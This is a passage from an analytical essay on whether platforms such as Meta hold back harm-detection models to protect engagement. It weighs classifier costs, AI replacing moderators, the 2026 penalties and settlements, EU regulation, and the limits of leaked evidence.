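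Premise 1, that the company has or could build a good enough model, is therefore far stronger than it was in 2021. Its strength varies by harm and language, but a company can no longer reject it in general terms.

The nudity result counts against a simple version of the engagement argument, since Cunningham lists nudity among the sensitive posts that bring people back. The evidence is weak, though, because the reduction affected only about three views in every 10,000. Borderline content would be a better test because it is far more common and may hold attention. If poor technology was the main obstacle, companies should now be demoting borderline posts more as their models improve. Meta's announced successes nearly all involve scams, impersonation, hacked accounts and sexual material, which it already wanted to remove.

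### Computing power

Checking a short text is now very cheap. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025), a paper on moderating messages stored on the Ethereum blockchain, measured what several models charged to classify 1,000 bytes, or roughly 170 words of English. Meta says people produce "hundreds of billions" of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. If that means 300 billion, and each costs as much as one of these messages, the total would be:

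| Model | Cost per item | Cost per quarter | Share of Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | $0.000035 | $10 million | 0.02% |
| GPT-4.1 | $0.00069 | $207 million | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.00445 | $1.3 billion | 2.1% |

A platform could also check everything with the cheapest model and send only the most doubtful 1% to the most expensive one. That would cost about $24 million a quarter, less than half of what Meta would lose if people spent 0.1% less time on its apps. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark with overlapping violations and changing rules, supports splitting the work this way. It found large models such as GPT-5 performed best but may be too slow and expensive for real-time use, while mid-sized models could handle most routine moderation.

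These are public prices for text, and Meta can run its own models for less. Checking video costs more. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that images accounted for most of that cost, but that every model it tested was much cheaper than human reviewers and that compact models lost no accuracy.

Computing power can be scarce even inside a rich company. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters that Meta was putting so many resources into virtual reality and AI in 2023 that it ordered safety staff to limit their use of its computers and "keep the lights on". Meta had already acknowledged a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection in a 2022 document, and it then laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had since substantially increased its staff working on scam ads.

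In 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $72 billion on capital projects, so it could have afforded more computing for safety. The orders suggest that managers expected other projects to earn more or matter more. That motive is commercial, but it could also lead them to shelve a model that had no effect on engagement. Scarce computing can't explain why Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" demotion, because Facebook had already built and tested the stronger version.

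### Replacing moderators with AI

When AI saves money, companies adopt it quickly. In March 2026 Meta said it would rely less on outside moderation firms over the next few years as it introduced more advanced AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among these firms. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to let a system take the lead only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods in every test. People would still decide the most serious cases, including final appeals against account bans.

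Hutchinson (2026), citing the Financial Times, wrote in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review tasks by June and that the company aimed to reach 90% by the end of the year. Both figures are for tasks, although the headline refers to staff. The target covers only certain content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

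In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had gone badly. They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and AI that missed nuance and wrongly removed posts, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true, since an average improvement can hide worse results in some languages.

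The monitoring group Repro Uncensored counted 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the 2025 rate, but the numbers are very small for a company of Meta's size and may partly reflect how many people know about the group.

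Other companies have the same motive. The TikTok safety employee who spoke to the BBC said his company had replaced some moderators with AI. Researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, judged a new moderation model by its "stripping rate", the share of items it could approve or block without human review. The model improved this rate by 15.3% on a video platform, according to *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025). A model can raise its stripping rate just by confidently approving more harmless posts, which saves labour but doesn't reduce anyone's exposure to harm.

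This readiness to automate could come from a wish to cut costs or to protect engagement. Replacing a reviewer with a program saves a salary and doesn't by itself make the feed less engaging. The two motives would conflict if a cheaper system also found many more of the posts that hold people's attention. A company that cared only about cost would let the system remove them all, while one protecting engagement would raise the threshold for removal until removals fell again.

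The employees' complaints also bear on the first explanation, concern about wrongful removals. If Meta replaced reviewers knowing that this would cause more mistakes in some languages, it put saving money ahead of avoiding those mistakes. Meta's test results would be evidence against that charge if they hold across languages.

### Who decides what a good feed is

Even if a model were free and perfectly accurate, a platform would still have to decide what to aim for. Some people think a company shouldn't steer billions of users towards its own idea of social good, since users can't vote its executives in or out. Facebook's dispute over fairness shows how hard it is to avoid such judgements. Its guidelines listed four definitions of a fair model, some of which can conflict, and engineers could choose among them.

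Another Facebook team's proposal raises the same problem. The team found that people who engaged with melancholy posts, a possible sign of depression, could see more and more of them. It suggested that Facebook stop ranking posts for these users only to maximise engagement. The former researcher who described this to Hao said that leaders hesitated over anything that reduced engagement, though Facebook said it could find no documentation of the proposal. A manager could also have objected, for reasons unrelated to engagement, to a company guessing who is depressed and changing their feed without asking.

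But ranking only by engagement is also a value judgement, because the platform has decided to count clicks and give predicted harm no weight. Facebook also acted on its own idea of a good feed with its 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions", which was expected to increase comments as well. A company that objected to such judgements on principle would have to reject them even when they were expected to increase engagement.

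Meta's new standard in 2025 was that people should be able to say on its platforms whatever they can say on television or in Congress. EFF criticised the company for applying this selectively, particularly by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Platforms could avoid judging for users more consistently by letting them choose how much weight the feed gives to predicted harm. The default would still matter a great deal because few people change their settings, as Instagram found with its "Take a Break" reminder.

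### Predictions that differ

The clearest evidence would come from comparing pairs of similar models that differ in one respect, such as their effect on sessions. The table shows what a company would do if it had only one of these motives.

| Motive | The company would hold back | The company would launch |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting engagement | An accurate model that reduces sessions | A model with the same error rate that leaves sessions unchanged |
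| Avoiding wrongful removals | A model that removes many harmless posts, even if sessions rise | An accurate model that reduces sessions, and mild demotions on weaker evidence |
| Avoiding political trouble | A model that mostly affects one party's supporters | An equally accurate model for a harm with no party divide |
| Waiting for better technology | A model that fails its accuracy tests | Any model that passes, including one that demotes borderline posts |
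| Saving money | An accurate model that needs more computing or staff | A model that replaces reviewers, even if it finds no more harm |
| Not imposing its own values | Any ranking based on the company's idea of social good, even if it raises engagement | Controls that let users choose, with a prominent prompt to set them |

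## Whether lawsuits, fines and regulation outweigh the engagement loss

A large enough penalty could override any of these motives. Premise 5 of the incentive argument is that law, advertisers, reputation and conscience don't outweigh the engagement or revenue a company would lose. In 2026, American court cases involving sums from $6 million to $25 billion tested the legal part of that premise.

### Meta's own comparison

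Meta's staff considered regulatory fines over scam ads certain and expected penalties of up to $1 billion, according to internal documents described in the Reuters series collected by The Pulitzer Prizes. A November 2024 document put Meta's revenue from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, at $3.5 billion every six months. That almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement, according to the document, which also said that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Andy Stone, the Meta spokesman, said that this was not company policy.

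At that rate, Meta would earn back a $1 billion fine in less than eight weeks. But revenue overstates what Meta loses by blocking an ad, because it can resell the space. A fine also gives the company a reason to act only if acting would make the fine less likely or smaller. Suppose that blocking the ads costs L in net revenue and lowers the probability of a fine, F, from q₀ to q₁. Blocking them then pays when

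(q₀ − q₁) × F > L

The riskier scam ads bring Meta about $7 billion a year. If Meta removed them and couldn't resell the space, its annual revenue loss, L, would be about $7 billion. If the next bidders paid 90% as much, L would be about $0.7 billion.

| Fine | Fall in its probability | Expected saving | Does blocking pay without resale? | Does it pay with 90% resale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None (certain either way) | $0 | No | No |
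| $1 billion | 50 points | $0.5 billion | No | No |
| $1 billion | 100 points | $1 billion | No | Yes |
| $10 billion | 50 points | $5 billion | No | Yes |
| $25 billion | 30 points | $7.5 billion | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the most relevant to the Meta documents. If Meta expected to pay the fine whatever it did, the fine was a cost of its past conduct and gave it no reason to change. The table covers only one year. If Meta had to block the ads for three years to avoid a single fine, L would be $2.1 billion even with resale, and a $1 billion fine could never outweigh it.

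Regulators did influence Meta where they seemed likely to act. In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with a plan to concentrate on scams in countries where the company feared regulators would act soon, instead of cracking down everywhere at once. The formula predicts this, since enforcement in those countries reduces expected fines the most. Premise 5 can therefore be false in one country and true in another, even when the ads and the fraud model are the same.

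### The verdicts and orders of 2026

The sums that American courts awarded against Meta in 2026 were mostly unrelated to scam ads. The table compares them with Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion.

| Outcome | Basis | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, March | Misleading the public about young users' safety | $375 million | 0.19% | Meta said it would appeal |
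| Los Angeles jury, March | Harm to one young user | $6 million, shared with YouTube | 0.003% | Both companies disputed the verdict |
| New Mexico judge, August | Public nuisance | $567 million | 0.28% | Five years of court supervision ordered |
| Settlement with 47 states and five other jurisdictions, August | Harm to minors, deception and collecting children's data | Up to $17.1 billion | 8.5% | Approved, with no admission of wrongdoing |
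| New Mexico judge, October | Misleading statements about privacy and moderation | $25 billion | 12.4% | Meta expected to appeal |

In the first phase of New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta, jurors found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. The state had asked for about $2.1 billion, as Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026) reported. In the second phase, a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards remedies for the youth mental-health crisis and to change Facebook and Instagram, according to the state's announcement, *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*. The two sums add up to $942 million, which Fortune (2026) compared with Meta's profit of about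 $60 billion in 2025. At that rate, Meta earns $942 million in less than six days.

The Los Angeles verdict is far smaller, but it went to a single plaintiff. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the August settlement resolved the states' claims but not those of individuals and school districts. If 3,000 more people won $6 million each, the total would be $18 billion, more than the settlement.

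The $25 billion order is the largest and the least secure. It came from a separate case that New Mexico brought in 2021, after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica harvested data from millions of Facebook users. Jurors found 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders misleading, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). They multiplied the statements by their potential audience in the state to get more than 43 million violations. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219.5 billion. Judge Francis Mathew cut it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

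Meta had proposed a limit of $3.45 billion. It argues that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. Legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones that the method of counting was the weakest part of the order. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, asked how many times the same company could deceive the same person. But to bring the legal maximum below $25 billion, an appeal court would have to cut the number of violations to under 5 million, about 11% of what the jury found. A court could also reduce the penalty as unconstitutionally excessive without changing the count.

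Companies usually benefit from delay, because paying in several years costs them less than paying today. But this order carries 15% interest a year, or about $10.3 million a day. If Meta appealed for four years and lost, it would owe about $40 billion.

New Mexico's lawyers had argued that only a sum large enough to affect Meta's share price would change the company's behaviour, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement. Investors may have expected an appeal to reduce the sum, and the company was about to publish its quarterly results, so the rise is weak evidence of how seriously Meta took the order.

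Even the guaranteed part of these sums is large compared with the losses that can block a safety change. Meta will pay the settlement over ten years, so the guaranteed $12 billion averages $1.2 billion a year. In the hypothetical launch decision, the full version of the harm model reduced sessions by 0.3%. If revenue fell in proportion, that would cost Meta about $600 million a year at its 2025 revenue. If launching such a model would have spared Meta the settlement, it would have been worth launching on financial grounds alone. So premise 5 no longer depends mainly on the size of the penalties. It is harder to show that using a harm model more would make the penalties less likely.

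### What the August settlement requires

The settlement ended the Oakland trial in its second week. The four states at that trial had sought roughly $200 billion, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement. Texas made its own agreement, which brings the potential total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

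Meta is guaranteed to pay about $12 billion, but it owes the other $5 billion or so only if its rivals accept equivalent limits for teenagers and comparable payments. Bansal and Hendrix list those rivals as TikTok, YouTube and Snap, while Calvert mentions only TikTok and YouTube's owner, Google. By his figures, each of those two would pay about $5.3 billion. The states would then receive about $16 billion more, including Meta's extra payment, so they have a strong financial reason to pursue both companies. Meta's restrictions would also tighten, with a longer night-time block and a shorter daily limit.

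Most of the terms concern how long teenagers use the apps:

- Facebook and Instagram together may take up no more than two hours a day, not counting messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes.
- Teenagers can't use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., except to send messages.
- Meta must stop notifications during school hours and overnight, and interrupt use with pauses after 60 and 90 minutes.
- Like counts are hidden by default, and filters that imitate cosmetic surgery are banned.

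Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can loosen many of these restrictions. None of the restrictions requires Meta to demote a harmful post, but the daily limit could reduce the engagement Meta would lose by doing so. Suppose a teenager would spend three hours a day on Instagram with the current feed and two and a half with a cleaner one. Under the limit, this teenager spends two hours either way, so Meta loses no time by cleaning up the feed. Meta would still lose ten minutes from a teenager whose use would fall from 90 minutes to 80. The limit therefore weakens premise 2, that using the model lowers engagement, for the heaviest users, who might otherwise see the most harmful posts.

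Meta must also offer teenagers a non-personalised feed, which shows posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order. A chronological feed has no ranking score from which to subtract predicted harm, so Meta could hide or remove a post but not demote it. The feed would protect teenagers from recommended posts from strangers, but not necessarily from a friend's harmful post. Teenagers or their parents also have to turn it on, and few people change their settings.

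The terms on content bear more directly on how Meta uses harm models. Teenagers may see only material that suits Meta's "13+" setting, which excludes content such as self-harm, graphic violence and gambling. EFF (2026) observes that Meta is basically promising to continue what it already does, but that states can now take it to court over how it does so. In the threshold formula, the settlement increases the weight Meta gives to missing a harmful post in a teenager's feed, which should lead it to act on weaker evidence. EFF worries that Meta will act on evidence that is too weak. It points out that Meta has used these rules to remove information about abortion medication, and fears that attorneys general will press the company to hide posts about sexuality and reproductive health.

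#### An accuracy target for an age model

The settlement's only numerical standard for a model covers age, not harmful posts. Within two years, Meta's methods must wrongly class no more than 10% of users aged 16 and 17 as adults. For users aged 13 to 15, the limit is 3% if Meta licenses the method from another company and 5% if it develops its own. EFF objects that the settlement doesn't limit how many adults can be wrongly classed as teenagers. Meta only has to offer those adults an appeal.

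Meta could meet the standard with a crude model that puts many adults in teen accounts, but it would lose engagement. Suppose it checks 100 million adults. A model that met the standard but misclassified 8% of adults would subject 8 million people to the two-hour limit until they appealed. A better model that misclassified 2% would affect 2 million. In Liu and colleagues' theory, an ad-funded platform could earn more with an imperfect classifier. Here, a binding limit on how many teens are classified as adults, combined with the engagement lost when adults are classified as teens, gives Meta a commercial reason to want a more accurate model.

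The standard works because the parties could agree on what the model had to predict, and a test can compare its predictions with people's real ages. A similar standard for borderline posts would be much harder to write because someone would first have to decide which posts count as borderline, and American courts would probably question the government's right to decide that.

#### The auditor

An independent auditor will check whether Meta carries out the terms. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. It can take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

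This gives the auditor much better access than journalists or researchers have had. An auditor could see how a change that Meta tested but never launched performed, including its effect on sessions. But the auditor's task is to check whether Meta complies with the terms, and Meta could decide against strongly demoting harmful posts for adults without breaking any of them. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents and researchers couldn't check Meta's claims against the reports.

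The Center for Digital Democracy, an American advocacy group, welcomed the limits on teenagers' use but argued that checking whether a feature is on is different from examining the systems that decide who is a child. Likewise, an auditor can confirm that the night-time block works without examining how much weight the feed's ranking gives to predicted harm during the day.

### Penalties for harm and penalties for statements

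Two of New Mexico's three awards against Meta, the $375 million and the $25 billion, were penalties for misleading people. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, described the $375 million award as the result of "a basic deception claim". The $25 billion award covered statements Meta made from 2010 to 2021 about data practices, misinformation, hate speech and equal enforcement of the rules, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). The $567 million order and the Los Angeles verdict were about harm itself. The August settlement resolved both kinds of claim.

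American states have a legal reason to focus on platforms' statements and product design. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and the First Amendment protects many decisions about what to publish. New Mexico's Department of Justice said it deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher. News From The States reported that the judge in the child-safety case still repeatedly cited both laws as limits on what he could order. It is therefore easier for a state to punish a company for falsely claiming that it removes self-harm posts than to require the company to remove them.

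A company accused of misleading people can make its claims true, which might mean using its harm models more, or it can stop making the claims. Suppose a platform says it "removes content that encourages self-harm", but its classifier misses half of that content. Fixing the classifier might take years and reduce engagement, while changing the sentence to "we work to reduce such content" takes an afternoon. If the penalty is only for the statement, either change removes the legal risk, but rewording costs far less.

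A company's penalty can be worse if its staff knew about the problem. According to Hendricks, Judge Mathew found that Facebook kept making its promises after employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. Without internal research on the problem, the state might have found it harder to prove that the violations were wilful. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the company should do less research, or keep the results from people who speak in public. That would make the company less likely to build a useful harm model.

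A company that finds a serious risk and stays silent may still be liable. In the child-safety case, jurors considered whether Meta's "representations or omissions" gave an inaccurate picture of its platforms' risks, according to the judgment published by New Mexico Courts (2026). From a lawyer's point of view, this makes research even riskier, because it can produce findings that the company could be liable for not disclosing. The August settlement doesn't remove the problem. It bans Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's Office, but the company could comply by describing weak protections accurately.

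Penalties for harm can apply whatever the company says, but a plaintiff has to show that the platform caused the harm, and a teenager's depression may have many causes. If courts find liability in only a few cases, or find it whether or not the company used its best models, then using those models does little to reduce the company's legal risk, and it has little incentive to use them. Courts could strengthen the incentive by reducing damages for a company that had tested a safety measure and launched it.

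### The Digital Services Act

European law deals with ranking and moderation more directly. Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create at least once a year. These include risks to minors and to mental well-being. The companies must consider how their recommender and moderation systems affect each risk, then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce it, which can include changing their recommender systems. They must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, pay for yearly independent audits and publish versions of the reports.

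Under these rules, a company can't protect itself by not studying a problem, because failing to assess a risk is itself a breach. Regulators can also ask why a platform didn't launch a demotion that its own tests showed would greatly reduce a serious risk with few mistakes. But the Act doesn't specify how much engagement a platform must give up. A company could argue that a weaker version of the demotion was proportionate, and the European Commission would have to show that it wasn't.

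The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, that would have been about $12 billion in 2025, roughly the same as the guaranteed part of the American settlement. Suppose Europe brought in a quarter of Meta's revenue, and a safety change made only there reduced that part by 1%. The change would cost Meta about $500 million a year. The threat of a maximum fine would justify that cost if the change lowered the yearly probability of the fine by about four percentage points.

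Fines have been much smaller in practice. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. The breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, not the ranking of harmful posts. Meta takes in that much revenue in about six hours, and even if the $500 million change were certain to prevent a fine of that size, the saving wouldn't justify it.

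In 2026, the Commission began to focus more directly on how platforms rank content. In January it extended its investigation of X to cover the company's recommender systems. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender, and that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission's preliminary case against Meta over scam ads comes closest to addressing the use of a harm model, because it concerns whether Meta's detection is adequate. The preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta are evidence of growing pressure, but they do not establish a breach.

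### Advertisers

Advertisers can act faster than courts and don't have to prove a violation. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies joined Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign to pause advertising on Facebook over hate speech and misinformation. Facebook's revenue for that quarter still rose 22%, to $21.5 billion. Zuckerberg had told employees he expected the advertisers to return soon.

Facebook could withstand the boycott partly because it had millions of other advertisers, most of them small businesses, that could buy the ad space. If companies responsible for 10% of spending left and their replacements paid 90% as much, revenue would fall by only 1%. A platform that depends more on large brands is more vulnerable to a boycott, as Twitter was after Musk bought it, although its average ad price had more than recovered by 2024.

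A platform can also satisfy advertisers by moving their ads and leaving harmful posts where they are in the feed. Advertisers mainly want to avoid appearing beside such posts, and since 2023 Meta has offered them AI filters that keep their ads away from content they consider unsuitable. Pressure from advertisers may therefore lead a company to build a better harm model and use it only to place ads.

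Acting together has also become riskier for advertisers. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an industry group that set common standards for where ads should appear, closed in August 2024, days after X sued it, alleging an illegal boycott. In June 2025, US regulators allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG to merge on condition that they did not coordinate to steer spending away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. An individual company can still advertise elsewhere, but on a platform with millions of other bidders, that barely changes the price of ads.

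## How much the evidence can show

Most of what outsiders know about how platforms use harm models comes from documents that employees copied or passages that lawyers chose to quote. Those employees and lawyers usually wanted to expose a problem or win a case, not to give a representative picture.

### What each kind of source can establish

The table ranks seven kinds of source by how much each can establish on its own about whether a company held back a model and why.

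| Rank | Source | What it can establish | What it is prone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomised test | How a change affects exposure and use | Short duration, missed effects on authors |
| 2 | Internal decision memo | What managers decided and the reason they gave colleagues | Second-hand summaries, reasons chosen to persuade |
| 3 | Sworn testimony | What the witness saw and heard | Poor memory, guesses about other people's motives |
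| 4 | Plaintiffs' brief | That certain documents and testimony exist | Short extracts chosen to win a case |
| 5 | Press account of unseen documents | The same, usually with the company's reply | Missing context that readers can't check |
| 6 | Anonymous insider | That a claim deserves checking | Grievances, and errors that are hard to trace |
| 7 | Company statement | The company's position, and figures that only it has | Leaving out unfavourable facts |

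Randomised tests come first because random assignment rules out most other explanations for an effect. But even a perfect test can't show why managers rejected a change. A decision memo is better evidence of their reasons, especially if it was written before anyone expected a lawsuit.

Legal briefs are only slightly stronger evidence than press accounts. Lawyers have more reason than journalists to slant a story, but the company being sued has the original documents and can show the judge where a quotation misleads. The public usually can't check quotations against the originals. Many documents cited in a November 2025 filing against Meta and other platforms remained under seal, and most of the others appeared only as extracts or with redactions, according to POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms*.

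A Meta researcher's remark that "IG is a drug" has been widely repeated. She testified that she had been sarcastic, according to Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*, a summary of press reports. A sarcastic remark can express a real worry, but it isn't a research finding. Retelling also adds errors, as when a campaign group presented the hypothetical "100% confidence" case as a real event.

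Testimony has the advantage that the other side can question the witness. Before the Oakland trial, Meta asked the judge to exclude Arturo Béjar, alleging that he had destroyed records by using disappearing messages with state attorneys general, according to MLex's *Meta asks US judge to block Bejar testimony* (2026). Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* reports that the judge refused, calling the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness". If Meta is right about the messages, nobody can now check whether the states' lawyers influenced his account, but what he says he observed at Meta can still be compared with the company's own files.

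Company statements rank last because the company has the most to gain from a favourable account and can choose which true facts to include. Some deserve more trust because lying would be risky. Meta gave its answers about automatic deletion under penalty of perjury, and false statements to investors can also be costly. Admissions that hurt the company are also more credible, such as Zuckerberg's statement to investors that showing fewer viral videos had reduced time spent on Facebook.

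### Opinions, plans and decisions

An internal document may record an employee's opinion rather than a company decision. New America's *Meta's Missteps* explains that many of the documents Frances Haugen took from Facebook are conversations on Workplace, the company's internal discussion board. An engineer's post there saying that ranking hurt teenagers may be well founded, but it doesn't show that anyone with authority agreed with it, or even read it.

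Evidence that a company planned something also doesn't show that it carried out the plan. Meeting notes released in October 2026 record Meta executives hoping to turn academics against Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to poor mental health in teenagers. One executive hoped that "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, would write a critical article. Gelman says nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt (Heer, 2026, *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*).

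It can also be unclear what the people in charge knew. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said at the Oakland trial that it was "news to me" that employees had limited his exposure to data on teenagers' safety (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). If he didn't see a finding, he can't have rejected it, though a leader whose staff avoid giving him bad news bears some responsibility for that. Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits* reports that a magistrate judge ordered Meta before the trial to hand over records of who had viewed and edited dozens of exhibits. Such records can show whether a proposal reached the person who supposedly turned it down.

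Even when a document comes from a real launch review, the engagement loss it records may not be the reason for the decision. Launch tests routinely measure sessions, so the loss will appear in the test report even if reviewers rejected the change because it demoted too many harmless posts. The summary of the "bad for the world" test is better evidence because the team itself gave the fall in sessions as its reason for changing approach.

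### The missing denominator

Suppose a firm considers 200 safety changes, launches 180 and rejects 20. An employee leaks documents on 10 of the rejections, so the leak contains only rejections even though the firm approved 90% of the changes. A second firm rejects 20 of the 25 changes it considers, and its leak also contains 10 rejections.

| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Changes considered | 200 | 25 |
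| Launched | 180 | 5 |
| Rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Rejections the public sees | 10 | 10 |
| True rejection rate | 10% | 80% |

The public sees the same thing in both cases. A leak like this proves that rejections happen, but not how often.

A selective leak can also misrepresent why a firm rejected changes. Suppose the first firm rejected 6 changes to protect engagement and 14 because they made too many mistakes. The employee is most disturbed by the engagement rejections, so the leak includes all 6 of those and 4 of the others. Engagement then appears to explain 60% of the rejections, when it explains 30%.

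But a high approval rate wouldn't clear the first firm either. Each of its 180 launches could have cut harmful views by 0.1%, while each of the 20 changes it rejected would have cut them by 2%. Assuming the effects add, the launches would have cut harmful views by 18% in total, and the rejected changes would have cut them by another 40%. The firm would then have given up more than two-thirds of the available reduction despite approving nine in ten changes.

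The missing denominator is therefore a list of all the changes a company considered, with each one's measured effects and its outcome. With such a list, an analyst could estimate how much each effect influenced the decisions:

log-odds of launch = a + b × harmful views prevented − c × sessions lost − d × harmless posts demoted

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of launch divided by the chance of rejection. If c is close to zero, lost sessions had little effect on the launch decision once the benefits and mistakes were taken into account. If c is large, b ÷ c is the number of sessions the company was willing to lose for each harmful view prevented. This ratio estimates λ, the weight on predicted harm, from the company's behaviour instead of its statements.

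The estimate would be rough because the first firm has only 20 rejections. A common rule of thumb calls for about ten for each factor in the formula, or 30 for these three. The list would also have to include ideas that staff dropped before review. If staff know that a loss of 0.1% of sessions means rejection, few will propose a change that would lose more, and the company will seem to approve almost everything.

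### Gaps in what outsiders can see

Most of the evidence concerns Meta, largely because its employees copied so many documents. *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases* (Hughes, 2026) reports that former employees who took documents were crucial to the states' cases. A company that studies the harms it causes also produces more material to leak. The scarcity of documents from X and Snap is therefore not evidence that they use their models more fully than Meta, or that they behave as Meta did.

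Much of the evidence on ranking also dates from before 2022, because Haugen's documents end in 2021. Meta has rebuilt many of its models since, and language models have removed some of the technical excuses. The scam documents are newer, and so is some of the trial evidence, including a July 2023 chat that lawyers in Oakland showed jurors (MLex, 2026). They also showed jurors another internal document, in which staff attributed a reliance on optional safety tools to "constraints to minimize harm to the ecosystem". "Ecosystem" may well mean engagement, but the quoted passage doesn't define it, and the tools aren't harm classifiers.

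Settlements end trials before the evidence is fully tested. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Mosseri had only just begun to testify in Oakland when Meta settled, and that the jury had been expecting to hear from Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg might have confirmed that he rejected certain proposals because of their effect on engagement, or given a convincing different reason.

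Outside experiments can't measure how authors or a whole network would respond to a change. Suppose an author with 10,000 readers writes angry posts, and an experiment hides those posts from 1% of users. The author loses about 100 readers and probably doesn't notice. If the platform hid the posts from everyone, the author would lose the whole audience and might write calmer posts, or leave and take some readers along. Engagement could end up higher or lower than the experiment suggested. The platform could measure this by applying the change to entire communities chosen at random, but outside researchers can't do that with a few hundred volunteers using browser extensions.

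### Research that companies stop or withhold

Leakers and lawyers select evidence that makes companies look worse, but companies control the data and decide whether studies continue, which can make them look better. The best-known example of this control is Meta's 2020 "deactivation study", code-named Project Mercury. Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. After a week without Facebook, people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted by RNZ (2025). The school districts suing Meta allege that the company then called off further work and didn't publish the result.

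Meta says the study was a pilot that failed. People who give up Facebook know they have done it, and may feel better because they expect to. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study was designed to overcome these "expectation effects" but didn't, and that this was "the reason this study did not continue", according to LegalReader. Firstpost reported that he also said the study showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

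Expectation effects are a problem for any study of this kind, because researchers can't give people a fake version of quitting. Meta raised much the same objection internally before the lawsuit, when, according to the districts' filing, it blamed the "existing media narrative". But some staff disagreed at the time. One researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the conduct of tobacco companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

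Meta could resolve part of the disagreement by publishing separate results for people who expected to feel better and people who didn't. If both groups improved equally, expectations would be a poor explanation for the improvement. Either way, the results wouldn't show whether Meta held back a harm model, because the study measured the effect of leaving the whole product.

Stopping studies early can bias the research that remains, even if every decision to stop has a defensible reason. Suppose a company runs ten small pilots on a feature that does moderate harm, and by chance six detect the harm and four don't. If managers stop those six after looking harder for flaws in them, only the four that detected no harm become full studies. We can't assume that selective leaks cancel out this bias, because leaks mainly affect estimates of how often a platform rejects safety changes, while this bias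 affects estimates of how much harm the platform does.

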